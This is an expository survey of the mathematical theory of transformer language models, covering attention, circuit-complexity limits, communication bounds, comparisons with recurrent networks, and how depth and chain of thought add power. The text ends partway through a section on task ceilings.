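# Mathematical Theory of Large Language Models: Expressivity, Complexity, Optimisation, Size and Robustness

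## What a mathematical theory of language models tries to explain

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text and writes by picking one piece at a time. Almost all current models use a network design called the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions and sometimes trillions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers with full access to a model can read every weight and record what every component outputs on a given prompt, but these numbers don't explain how the model works, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*.

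A mathematical theory would supply part of the explanation by stating what a transformer of a given size can compute, which of those computations training finds, and how far performance falls when the input, the data or the weights change. Complexity theorists, statisticians, physicists and applied mathematicians each came to the subject with their own questions, and the results remain scattered. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and calls it fragmented. *Theory of Neural Language Models* (Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues), the report of a July 2025 seminar, says that a unified theory of what transformers can and cannot do is not yet in sight. Interest from outside the field is growing nonetheless. In November 2026, the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman made the case for mathematics to general readers in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can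 Help*.

### From text to a loss

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, show how the usual method, byte-pair encoding, builds them. In the string abcababc, the most common neighbouring pair is ab, so the method replaces it with a new symbol, d, giving dcddc. The most common pair is then dc, which it replaces with e, giving ede. This shortens the string from eight symbols to three but expands the vocabulary from three symbols to five. On real text, the procedure gives most of the common words their own token. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German.

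The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. The entries of these vectors are learned during training, along with the other weights. The number of entries in each vector is the model's width, which was 512 in the original transformer. The model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because the attention formula below does not account for word order.

The model's job rests on an identity from probability. The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

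p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The model uses the same weights to compute every factor. Training adjusts these weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log(probability given to the true next token). If a model gives the true tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 at three positions, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, and the average is 1.46. Baptista and colleagues show that this loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution over texts is from the true one, plus a constant. The constant is the entropy of the text, so even a perfect model has a loss above zero, because many sentences have more than one good continuation.

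### One attention step by hand

Each layer first moves information between positions and then processes each position separately. Attention does the moving. Three learned matrices turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score, and the output is an average of the values in which high-scoring positions weigh more:

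Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a query. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total, so the resulting weights are positive and sum to one.

A toy model of width 2 represents the tokens "dogs", "and" and "cats" by the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first coordinate marks animals. The key and value matrices leave vectors unchanged, while the query matrix doubles the first coordinate and sets the second to zero. The calculation at "cats" runs as follows.

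1. The query is (2, 0).
2. Its dot products with the three keys are 2, 0 and 2. Division by √2 gives 1.41, 0 and 1.41.
3. The exponentials are 4.11, 1 and 4.11, so the weights are 0.446, 0.108 and 0.446.
4. The weighted average of the values is (0.89, 0.55).
5. The layer adds this output to its input (1, 1), which gives (1.89, 1.55).

The query matrix selected the first coordinate, and the two animal tokens received 89% of the weight. The residual connection, which is the addition in the last step, lets a layer compute a correction to its input instead of rebuilding everything the input contained.

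Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a usable range. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. They use d = 64, so a typical score would be about 8 in size. Since e⁸ is about 3,000, one position could take nearly all the weight and leave almost no gradient for training. Dividing by 8 brings typical scores back to about 1.

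The layer also has a mask, which sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity so that no position receives information from the tokens it is used to predict. Several attention operations, called heads, run in parallel (eight in the original transformer). After attention, a small two-step network acts on each position: FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. This network has its own residual connection. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors to keep their size stable across layers. After the last layer, another matrix and softmax turn the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

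### Expressivity, complexity, optimisation, robustness

These equations define a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights. *Expressivity* refers to which functions a transformer can compute with some setting of the weights. *Optimisation* is the search for a good setting, normally by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The search may fail to find a suitable setting even when one exists, and much of the theory concerns this gap between what a transformer can compute and what it learns in training.

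*Complexity* has two senses. Computational complexity is the time, memory or circuit size needed to compute a function. Statistical complexity is the effective size of a learned model, which governs how much data is needed to determine the model. A function can easily have low computational complexity and high statistical complexity. For example, finding a number in a directory of a million random phone numbers takes one lookup, but learning the directory requires seeing all million entries.

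*Robustness* is how little performance falls under a stated change, and the stated change matters, because at least four quite different things go by the name:

- **Changed inputs.** A user misspells a word, or an attacker adds a string to the prompt. The weights stay the same.
- **Corrupted training data.** Some of the training text is wrong, or someone planted it, and the damage enters through the weights.
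- **Damaged or rounded weights.** An engineer removes components of a finished model or stores each weight in fewer bits. Quanta Magazine describes a curious finding here, "emergent self-repair": researchers switched off part of a model, and other components took over its function.
- **Longer tasks.** The input or the chain of steps is longer than anything in training, and small errors have more room to build up.

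Success on one carries no promise about another. Self-repair, for instance, is no evidence that a model copes with misspelled prompts.

The standard measure of robustness to changed inputs is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest K for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K|x − y| for all x and y. For example, the function f(x) = 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, so changing the input by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3.

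A 2020 theorem by Michael Hahn, which Barcelo and colleagues describe, connects this yardstick to expressivity. It applies to transformers that use softmax attention, have bounded position vectors, and apply only functions with finite Lipschitz constants at each position. In such a transformer, changing one symbol in an input of length n shifts the output by at most a constant times 1/n. This is because attention averages over tokens, and with fixed parameters the scores stay in a fixed range, so one token among a thousand gets only on the order of a thousandth of the attention weight. The bound makes the transformer robust but limits what it can compute. If the outputs for "yes" and "no" must differ by some minimum amount, then on long inputs changing a single symbol cannot change the answer, so the transformer can solve only trivial yes-or-no problems. Many later constructions are more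 expressive because they drop one of the assumptions.

### The balance that deep networks upset

In *Deep learning*, Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) set out three goals that any method of statistical prediction must balance. It must be expressive enough to capture rich data, control statistical complexity to make good use of limited data, and be computationally efficient. The classical compromise combines a flexible model, an explicit penalty on complexity, and a convex loss. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so going downhill always leads to the lowest point.

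Behind the compromise stands a guarantee called uniform convergence. Write L(f) for the true average loss of a function f and L̂(f) for its loss on the training sample. If the class F of available functions is simple enough for the amount of data, then the largest gap over the class,

sup over f in F of |L(f) − L̂(f)|,

is small. Whichever function the optimiser picks, its training loss is then a fair guide to its loss on new data.

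Neither half of this arrangement holds for deep networks. Their loss is far from convex, yet simple gradient methods find near-perfect fits. They can also fit noisy data almost exactly, with no explicit penalty, and still predict well, which Bartlett and colleagues call benign overfitting. A function class rich enough to fit noise also contains functions that fit the sample but fail everywhere else, so the guarantee above is not useful here.

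Bartlett and colleagues propose that spare parameters make the optimisation easy and that gradient descent itself favours some perfect fits over others. Both claims are conjectures for realistic networks. The loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)² shows how gradient descent can favour one fit. Infinitely many settings of the two weights give zero loss, including (2, 0), (5, −3) and (1, 1). The slope is always the same with respect to each weight, so weights that start at (0, 0) stay equal and arrive at (1, 1). This is the zero-loss setting nearest the origin, even though the loss includes no penalty for large weights. In the cases they can analyse, the fitted function splits into a simple part that predicts and a spiky part that absorbs the noise and does little harm.

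Those cases are mostly linear models and two-layer networks, and none of the results they review shows any benefit from depth. Language models also fit the picture only in part. Baptista and colleagues report that Meta trained its LLaMA-2 models, one of which has 7 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That is nearly 290 tokens per parameter in the 7-billion model, far too many for it to fit exactly. So the surprise about optimisation applies to language models unchanged, but the one about overfitting needs restating.

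### Worst cases and typical behaviour

Uniform convergence covers the worst function in a class, and Hahn's theorem covers every choice of weights that meets its assumptions. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a different sort of theory, called *learning mechanics*. It would describe the training process and averages over many weights and examples, and would aim for accurate predictions of typical behaviour more than rigorous bounds. They model it on physics, where the ideal gas law predicts the pressure in a container without tracking individual molecules.

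Replacing worst-case theorems with predictions about the average gives up guarantees that hold even when an adversary chooses the input. Worst-case theorems are therefore still necessary for questions about attacks or guaranteed reliability, but their bounds have mostly been too loose to help explain why ordinary training works so well.

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a mechanics is emerging, and they are open about what each still lacks.

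| Line of evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable settings | Networks without nonlinear steps learn the strongest patterns in the data first | A general solvable model that is nonlinear in both data and weights |
| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks either barely change their internal features or learn new ones, depending on how the weights scale with width | Proof that real networks approximate infinite ones |
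| Simple empirical laws | Loss falls as a power of model size, data and computing power (a scaling law) | A way to predict the exponents in advance |
| Theories of training settings | A step size tuned on a narrow model also suits a wide one, under the right scaling rule | A full account of why this works at practical widths |
| Universal behaviour | Networks of different designs learn similar internal representations | Agreement on how to measure similarity, on which the finding depends |

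### Whether such a theory is possible

Simon and colleagues give three reasons why decades of unsuccessful attempts by able people don't rule out a theory: many of the phenomena worth explaining appeared only with recent large models, experiments are now cheap and fast, and major sciences usually took decades too. The update rule for the weights is known exactly, and a researcher can log every quantity in a training run. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay by a sympathetic researcher, contrasts this with physics, where people usually found special cases long before the underlying law. For neural networks, the law came first, and the difficulty is the complexity of what follows from it.

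*Quick paper review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that the theory's applications are weak. The reviewer says that the theory has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that engineers who train language models reported not using it. The reviewer allows one exception, the rules for carrying training settings from small models to large ones, but says trial and error or a toy model would have produced those too. Simon and colleagues count more successes, including scaling laws and some newer optimisers. The two sides disagree partly about how much credit the theory deserves for such advances. Predicting scaling exponents before measuring them would be a cleaner test, but Simon and colleagues say no theory can yet do that reliably in realistic settings.

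Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a model's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its behaviour to psychology. The reviewer accepts the comparison and concludes that a theory that will never recover the algorithm inside a particular network, or be used to audit one, falls short of the paper's title. The two sides largely agree about the theory's scope, since Simon and colleagues say themselves that it should not aim to describe everything.

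Others doubt that people need to do this work, because they expect AI to explain how it works before people can. Simon and colleagues reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from human scientists working with AI, and that people need a theory they can read in order to oversee AI. The second claim is a forecast from April 2026, and further progress in AI is more likely to overturn it than the other two.

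There is disagreement about how much of the explanation lies in the data. One commenter on the review argued that sophisticated theories of learning have had so little connection to leading models that the explanation must lie in the structure of the data. The reviewer replied that the learner's own tendencies matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. Simon and colleagues want a theory that covers both, but the theory of data is less developed. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* reports no satisfying theory of data and names the single-index model, y = g(w · x), as the nearest candidate. In this model, the output depends on the input only through a single direction w. Researchers can work out how hard w is to find for different choices of g, but English text depends on many more directions than one.

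## What a transformer can compute in one forward pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass takes the same number of sequential steps however long the prompt is. A longer prompt adds only parallel work. Boolean circuits of fixed depth share this property, and complexity theorists have studied them for decades. Most known limits on transformers come from treating them as such circuits or from counting the bits that attention can carry.

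### Three classes of circuit

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates with no loops. Each gate computes one bit from the inputs or from earlier gates, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many of them lie on the longest route from any input to the final gate. The basic gates are AND, OR and NOT. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each circuit has a fixed input length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length n.

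In the three classes below, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The first two definitions follow *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

- **AC0:** constant depth, with AND, OR and NOT gates that can take any number of inputs.
- **TC0:** the same, plus majority gates.
- **NC1:** depth proportional to log n, with NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates.

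TC0 contains AC0, and NC1 contains TC0. Parity, the question of whether the number of ones in the input is odd, lies in TC0 but provably not in AC0. A TC0 circuit solves it in three steps:

1. For each k, a gate tests whether at least k inputs are 1. A majority gate with some extra constant inputs can do this.
2. "Exactly k" is "at least k" and not "at least k + 1".
3. An OR gate checks whether the count is exactly 1, exactly 3, exactly 5 and so on.

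The depth of TC0 circuits does not grow with the number of inputs. It is not known whether NC1 contains any problem outside TC0, and several limits on transformers depend on the answer.

Theorists also require one simple algorithm to build every circuit in a family, a requirement called uniformity. Without it, as Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, the Nth circuit could store whether the Nth computer program ever halts, which no algorithm can work out in general.

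### Why logarithmic precision leads to TC0

In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that TC0 contains everything that a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can compute. Logarithmic precision means that, for an input of n tokens, each number is stored in a number of bits proportional to log n, just enough to count up to n or identify a position.

The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a small circuit. Much of the proof uses the fact that a constant-depth circuit can compute any function of c · log n bits by looking up the answer in a table. The table needs only nᶜ entries, one for each possible input. For a transformer of fixed width, the argument runs as follows.

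1. **Embeddings.** Each starting vector depends on one token and one position, which take about log n bits to write down. A table supplies it.
2. **Scores.** The score between two positions depends on two vectors, so a table also supplies the score and its exponential. The circuit does this for all n² pairs at once.
3. **Averages.** Attention then adds up n exponentials and n weighted values. This sum depends on all n positions, so no table of polynomial size can hold it. Majority gates can compute it by counting the ones in each binary column, as in the parity circuit, and combining the counts.
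4. **Everything else.** Division, the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward network act on one position at a time, so tables suffice again.
5. **Stacking.** Each layer has become a circuit of constant depth, and a fixed number of them still has constant depth.

Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that averaging is the only step that needs majority gates. It is also the step that fails at constant precision. If a running sum has eight significant bits, adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds back to 256, so the sum stops growing however many ones follow. Computing such a sum doesn't require majority gates, so the upper limit on what the transformer can compute falls to AC0, a result that Gan and colleagues credit to Li and others.

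A transformer that computes parity by counting ones needs more numerical precision as its input gets longer. If a head spreads its attention evenly over n bits, k of which are ones, its output is k/n. For 1,000 bits, 500 ones give 0.500 and 501 ones give 0.501. Telling adjacent counts apart takes about log n bits of precision, so no fixed precision is enough at every length.

### What padding settles about width, precision and uniformity

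The results so far give only upper bounds on what a transformer can compute. An ordinary transformer compares n² pairs of positions in each layer, so it is hard to see how it could simulate a circuit with n³ gates. Svete and colleagues get around this by padding the input with filler tokens, which let the transformer do more computation in parallel. With polynomially many filler tokens, transformers can compute everything these bounds allow.

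Padded transformers of fixed depth compute exactly AC0 at constant precision and exactly TC0 at logarithmic precision. Raising the precision further doesn't enlarge the class. Width doesn't affect the class either, once width times precision reaches the order of log n, the number of bits needed to tell n positions apart (about 20 for a million tokens). A constant-precision model stays within AC0 even at polynomial width, while constant width is enough to compute all of TC0 at logarithmic precision. The class is also the same whether attention uses softmax or averages only over the highest-scoring positions.

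Uniformity has a subtler effect. If a simple algorithm builds a separate transformer for each input length, these transformers can compute the same functions as circuits built by the same kind of algorithm. Earlier work showed that transformers with highest-score attention and a single set of weights for all lengths match TC0 under a stricter rule for building the circuits, and this version of TC0 may be a smaller class. The difference disappears when the model repeats its layers a number of times that grows with log n.

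The constructions need growing precision only for the activations, the numbers computed during the forward pass, so storing the weights in fewer bits doesn't by itself put the transformer in a lower complexity class. The constructions also use one filler token per gate as padding, so a circuit with n³ gates would need a billion filler tokens for a 1,000-token input. Svete and colleagues conjecture that without padding, transformers of realistic size can't solve some of the problems in each class.

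### How much one attention layer can carry

Width does affect how many bits attention can bring to one position. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) measures this with a task called function composition. A prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each mother, then ends with a question about the profession of John's mother. If g maps people to their mothers and f maps mothers to their professions, the answer is f(g(John)).

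We can split the prompt among three people. Grace holds g, Faye holds f, and Xavier holds the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message, but they can't talk to each other. Even if Grace tells Xavier who John's mother is, Faye doesn't know which entry of her table he needs. To guarantee that Xavier can answer, she has to send the whole table, which is n entries of log₂ n bits each.

An attention layer would give them a much shorter message. The output of a head is a weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights, and both sums split by owner:

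output = (F + G + X) / (F′ + G′ + X′)

For each head, Faye sends a vector F of d numbers and a single number F′. With H heads and p bits per number, she sends H(d + 1)p bits in total. If that is less than n log n, the layer must get some questions wrong.

Take a layer with 96 heads of dimension 128 and 16-bit numbers, and a table of n = 20,000 entries.

- Faye's message has 96 × 129 × 16 = 198,144 bits.
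- Her table has 20,000 × 14.29 ≈ 285,750 bits if its entries are random.
- The shortfall R is about 87,600 bits, or 4.38 bits per entry.

Fano's inequality, a standard bound on guessing from partial information, turns the shortfall into an error rate δ:

h(δ) + δ log n ≥ R/n

Here h(δ) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. At δ = 0.25 the left side is 0.81 + 3.57 = 4.38, so the layer must fail on at least about 25% of questions. The theorem gives the simpler but weaker bound R/(3n log n), which is 10.2% here. Peng and colleagues describe a scheme in which Faye sends as many complete entries as will fit, and it fails at most about 31% of the time. The best possible error in the three-person game is therefore between 25% and 31%.

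The theorem calls d the embedding dimension, but the proof counts the output of a single head, so d should be 128, not the full width of 12,288. The proof also assumes that Faye's partial sums fit into p bits, although a sum over thousands of tokens can need more bits than its terms. In the thesis *Expressivity and Learnability of Sequence Models* (2026), Bhattamishra allows for rounding and gets 3m(p + log N)H bits for an input of N tokens, counting messages in both directions. With m = 128 and a 40,000-token prompt, this is about 1.15 million bits, well above the size of Faye's table. Errors become unavoidable at about 14,350 entries on the simple count but only at about 76,000 on the cautious one, so the 25% figure holds for an idealised layer.

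Neither count applies to a model with a second layer. The first layer can copy the name of John's mother to the position of the question, and the second can look up her profession.

### Limits for several layers

For more layers, theorists long had only conditional results. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional limit. Their task chains L functions, each of which takes the previous result and one part of a query:

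i₁ = f₁(w₁), i₂ = f₂(w₂, i₁), …, i_L = f_L(w_L, i_{L−1})

The prompt lists the functions in reverse order and puts the query last. Because of the mask, the positions that hold the last function, which come first in the text, receive nothing from the query or from the functions applied before theirs, so they can't pick out the relevant entry in advance. The proof shows that after each layer, a large set of possible later functions would have produced exactly the same messages so far. After L layers, the set still contains two functions that require different answers, and the model gives the same answer for both.

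The theorem says that an L-layer transformer with a mask fails whenever

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)).

With one more layer, a model whose size grows only as a power of log n can solve the task. *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) builds on this theorem to find a function that models of any constant depth need polynomial width to compute. A very shallow quantum circuit followed by one AND gate can compute the same function.

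Without the mask, about log L layers suffice for the chained task. Chen and colleagues also show that proving a comparable limit for unmasked transformers would imply a breakthrough on circuits with threshold gates, which are closely related to majority gates. The known lower bounds for such circuits are much too weak, since simulating a single attention layer already takes about n² wires. The proof also relies on limited precision. According to *Indexing* (2026), the question is open for multi-layer transformers with unlimited precision, even with a mask.

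### Transformers and recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a hidden state of fixed size. State-space models are a modern version. Bhattamishra compares how large transformers and recurrent models have to be for the same task.

In the index lookup task, a model reads N symbols and then a position, and must output the symbol at that position. When the position arrives, a recurrent network has only its hidden state to work from. If the symbols are bits, the state must hold all N of them however many layers the network has, so a million symbols require at least 62,500 16-bit numbers.

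A one-layer transformer can do this with a width proportional to log N. The construction gives each position a vector nearly perpendicular to all the others. A million exactly perpendicular vectors would need a million entries each, but about 1,860 entries are enough if the dot product of two different vectors may be as high as 1/4. Multiplying the attention scores by about 30 then gives the right position more than three quarters of the attention. This factor has to grow with log N, so Hahn's theorem does not apply, because it assumes that scores stay in a fixed range.

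Recurrent networks can be much smaller than one-layer transformers when the task is to decide whether a string with two kinds of bracket is properly matched and never nested more than two deep. A recurrent network of constant size can do it, because it only has to store the brackets that are currently open, and there are at most two. A one-layer transformer's size must grow almost in proportion to the string's length N. To prove this, suppose one person holds the symbols at the odd positions and another holds those at the even positions. There are 2^(N−1) valid strings of length N, and the two people must exchange at least N − 1 bits to check a string. The transformer's single layer has to be large enough to carry those bits.

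| Task | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Index lookup | Grows linearly with N | One layer: logarithmic width |
| Brackets, depth at most two | Constant | One layer: nearly linear |
| Whether two strings are equal | Linear | One layer: nearly linear; two layers: logarithmic |
| Label of the nearest earlier example | Linear | Two layers: logarithmic |

These sizes don't include a transformer's working memory, which grows with the input even when its width barely does, because the model keeps a vector for every token. Bhattamishra defends the comparison by pointing out that researchers usually match language models by number of parameters. In the thesis's experiments, the tasks a model could represent compactly were generally also the ones on which it trained well.

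Theorists can also prove more about recurrent models. *Indexing* proves limits for recurrent networks, state-space models and a simplified form of masked attention without softmax, and these limits hold for several layers and unlimited precision. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) studies chains of K functions and proves that L rounds of communication require messages of length at least proportional to N/((L + 1)K²) when K is large enough. For fixed L and K, this bound is linear in N, whereas the bound for two-layer transformers grows only as n^(1/256).

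### Which limits depend on unproved conjectures

The communication bounds for transformers and the memory bounds for recurrent networks are unconditional. The result that constant-precision transformers cannot compute parity is also unconditional, because theorists have proved that parity lies outside AC0.

Transformers with logarithmic precision provably stay within TC0, but this rules out a task only if the task lies outside TC0, and for most natural candidates nobody has proved that. Some of them, such as tracking a long series of shuffles (a group word problem), are among the hardest problems in NC1, so they are out of reach if TC0 differs from NC1. Peng and colleagues rule out other tasks, including finding a path through a graph and evaluating a circuit, on the assumption that L differs from NL, meaning that an algorithm with logarithmic memory can solve more problems if it can also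 make lucky guesses. Assuming TC0 ≠ NC1 would also be enough, because these problems are at least as hard as everything in NC1.

Whether TC0 equals NC1 appears to be still open in early December 2026. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed as open whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, and a proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would have answered that. AI has since resolved several old, related problems. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results up to 7 October, includes a proof that randomness adds no power to logarithmic memory, but none of its complexity results separates TC0 from NC1. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, in late November. That result is about circuits that add and multiply, and it doesn't settle whether TC0 equals NC1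 either. A proof that TC0 ≠ NC1 would make the conditional limits unconditional, while a proof that the classes are equal would remove the limits that rest on this assumption alone.

### What these limits mean for a finite model

Circuit classes describe what happens as the input length n grows without bound. A deployed model has a maximum context length, so it can receive only finitely many inputs. Every function on those inputs has a constant-depth circuit, though the circuit may be an enormous lookup table. The TC0 upper bound on transformers therefore can't show that a particular model will fail on a particular prompt. If a problem lies outside TC0, no fixed-depth, logarithmic-precision transformer solves it at every length, but errors could begin at a hundred tokens or only at lengths beyond any prompt used in practice.

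The choice between AC0 and TC0 depends partly on how the model's precision is described. A model with 16-bit numbers and a context of 65,536 tokens can be described as having constant precision, because its hardware doesn't change, or logarithmic precision, because log₂ 65,536 = 16. Logarithmic precision is usually the more informative description, since it allows the model to count the tokens in its context.

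Bounds with explicit constants can be more informative, but the input lengths at which they apply vary enormously. For the layer with 96 heads, the simple counting bound for one-layer composition takes effect at about 14,350 entries, which is a long but possible prompt. For two such layers, Hdp is 196,608, and the theorem of Chen and colleagues applies only when n exceeds 196,608²⁵⁶, a number with more than 1,300 digits. The theorem therefore predicts nothing about prompts of realistic length, but it does show that depth and width can't always replace each other.

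Transformers can also fail on much smaller problems than a bound requires. The communication argument lets Faye and Grace encode their messages however they like, but attention can only send weighted sums. Peng and colleagues gave anecdotal examples of chatbots from early 2024 making mistakes on composition questions with far fewer facts than the theorem needs. Those chatbots had many layers, so the one-layer theorem can't explain their mistakes.

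## What extra depth and chain of thought add, and what attention costs

A single forward pass is limited because it has a fixed number of sequential steps. A model can add steps in two main ways. It can run some of its layers repeatedly, so that its depth grows with the input, or it can write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate tokens that it reads back before it answers. Both methods make transformers more powerful but take more time.

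### Multiplying a list of permutations

Theorists often test sequential computation with the group word problem, which gives a list of permutations and asks for their combined effect. Take five cards in the order ABCDE and two moves. Move p shifts the card in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1. Move q does the same with places 3, 4 and 5. For the list p, q, p, q, the running product is the arrangement after each move:

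ABCDE → CABDE → CAEBD → ECABD → ECDAB

Each step needs only the previous arrangement and the next move. The list p, p, q, q contains the same moves in a different order but ends at BCDEA, so counting the moves doesn't give the answer.

Counting is enough when order doesn't matter, as in adding numbers modulo 60, and majority gates can count. Constant-depth circuits can also handle any *solvable* group, one that breaks down into commutative pieces, by processing the pieces in a fixed number of stages. The moves p and q generate the smallest group that isn't solvable, the alternating group A5, made up of the 60 rearrangements of five items that take an even number of swaps.

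This makes A5 hard because its products can imitate logic gates. Doing p, then q, then undoing p, then undoing q gives AEBDC. Leaving out p and its reversal, or q and its reversal, returns the cards to ABCDE. So if one bit controls p and its reversal, and another controls q and its reversal, the cards end up in a new order only when both bits are 1, as in an AND gate. In a solvable group, nesting this construction deeply enough always returns the cards to their starting order, but in A5 it works at any depth. Each level makes the list of moves about four times longer, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes a list of about n² moves. David Barrington proved in 1989 that the A5 word problem is among the hardest in NC1, so fixed-depth transformers cannot solve it unless TC0 = NC1.

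### Depth that grows as log n

Instead of multiplying permutations one at a time, a model can combine neighbours in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 permutations. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a transformer can do this for an input of length n by repeating a block of eight layers about log₂ n times, with the same weights for every input length. The method works for every regular language, that is, any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. Each symbol acts as a function on the machine's states, and the model composes these functions in pairs.

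If every layer has its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. By this formula, 32 layers can handle 64 tokens and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and about 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

Depth also helps with graph connectivity, the question of whether a path leads from one node to another. The model first stores which pairs of nodes have a direct link. In each round it checks, for every pair (i, j), whether known paths lead from i to some node k and from k to j. Each round doubles the length of the paths covered, so seven rounds are enough for 128 nodes, and the construction fits in 32 layers. The construction also needs a filler token for each triple (i, k, j), or about 2.1 million for 128 nodes.

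Transformers with depth proportional to log n stay within TC1, the version of TC0 whose circuits may have depth proportional to log n. They therefore can't solve the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating a circuit, unless every problem in P has a very fast parallel algorithm. A fixed-depth transformer stays within TC0 even with polynomial width or padding.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers on 100 million A5 lists and recorded the greatest length at which the best run kept 95% accuracy. At width 512, the required depth was 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so doubling the length took about five more layers, close to the four in the construction. At depth 6, the greatest length was 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 for width w, so doubling the width added only about seven permutations. According to the first fit, going from 6 to 24 layers raises the length from 23 to about 313. Reaching 313 with six layers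 would take a width of about 2⁴⁹, though the width fit uses only four widths, none above 1,024.

### Chains of logarithmic, linear and polynomial length

A chain of thought can solve the word problem by writing the running product, one token per permutation. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves the more general result that a chain of t tokens can simulate t steps of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape.

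Each token records one action of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To choose the next action, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head, so it finds the head's position and looks for the last token written there. It finds the position by averaging the recorded moves, which gives the position divided by the number of tokens so far. Position 3 therefore appears as 0.3 after ten tokens and 0.15 after twenty. To make these values comparable, the construction stores the reciprocal of the token count beside the average. The vectors (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05) point in the same direction, so they become equal after normalisation and attention can match them.

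Conversely, an ordinary computer can reproduce t chain-of-thought tokens on an input of length n in roughly (n + t)² steps. Transformers with polynomially long chains therefore solve exactly the problems in P.

A chain of logarithmic length adds no such power. With a vocabulary of two symbols, there are only n³ possible chains of length 3 log₂ n. A circuit can test all of them in parallel by comparing each token with the one the transformer would write there, then keep the chain that matches at every position. This takes constant depth, so the transformer stays in TC0.

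| Extra computation | What transformers can then compute |
|---|---|
| Polynomial width or filler tokens, fixed depth | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Layers repeated about log n times | All regular languages and, with n³ filler tokens, graph connectivity; nothing outside TC1 |
| Chain of about log n tokens | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Chain of about n tokens | All regular languages; nothing that needs more than linear memory |
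| Chain of polynomial length | Exactly P |

The constructions use a slightly idealised transformer, in which attention averages over only the highest-scoring positions and each layer can normalise a selected part of its input. In 2024, Li and colleagues studied chains of thought at constant precision. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a chain lets a model with a constant number of layers solve serial problems that would otherwise take proportionally many layers.

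### The ceiling of a task

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but a trained model might write a chain and make little use of it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, bound what any transformer can do without the content of its chain. They define the ceiling of a task as

shallow_n(d, s) = the highest accuracy, on random inputs of length n, of any randomised circuit with depth at most d and size at most nˢ.

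The circuits have majority gates, as in TC0. Fixing d and s in advance rules out enormous lookup tables. Running a transformer a constant number of times amounts to running a constant-depth, or *shallow*, circuit, so the transformer's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling for suitable d and s. Three theorems follow, and they hold however the model was trained.

- **Necessity.** Replace the chain with something that doesn't depend on its content, such as filler or a restatement of the question, and accuracy is at most the ceiling. Writing the replacement and then answering are just two shallow stages.
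- **Depth.** Suppose a shallow circuit imitates the model's chains with error η, the largest difference in the probability of any set of chains, averaged over inputs. Then the model's accuracy is at most η above the ceiling. If a model scores 95% on a task with a ceiling of 2%, every shallow imitation has an error of at least 0.93.
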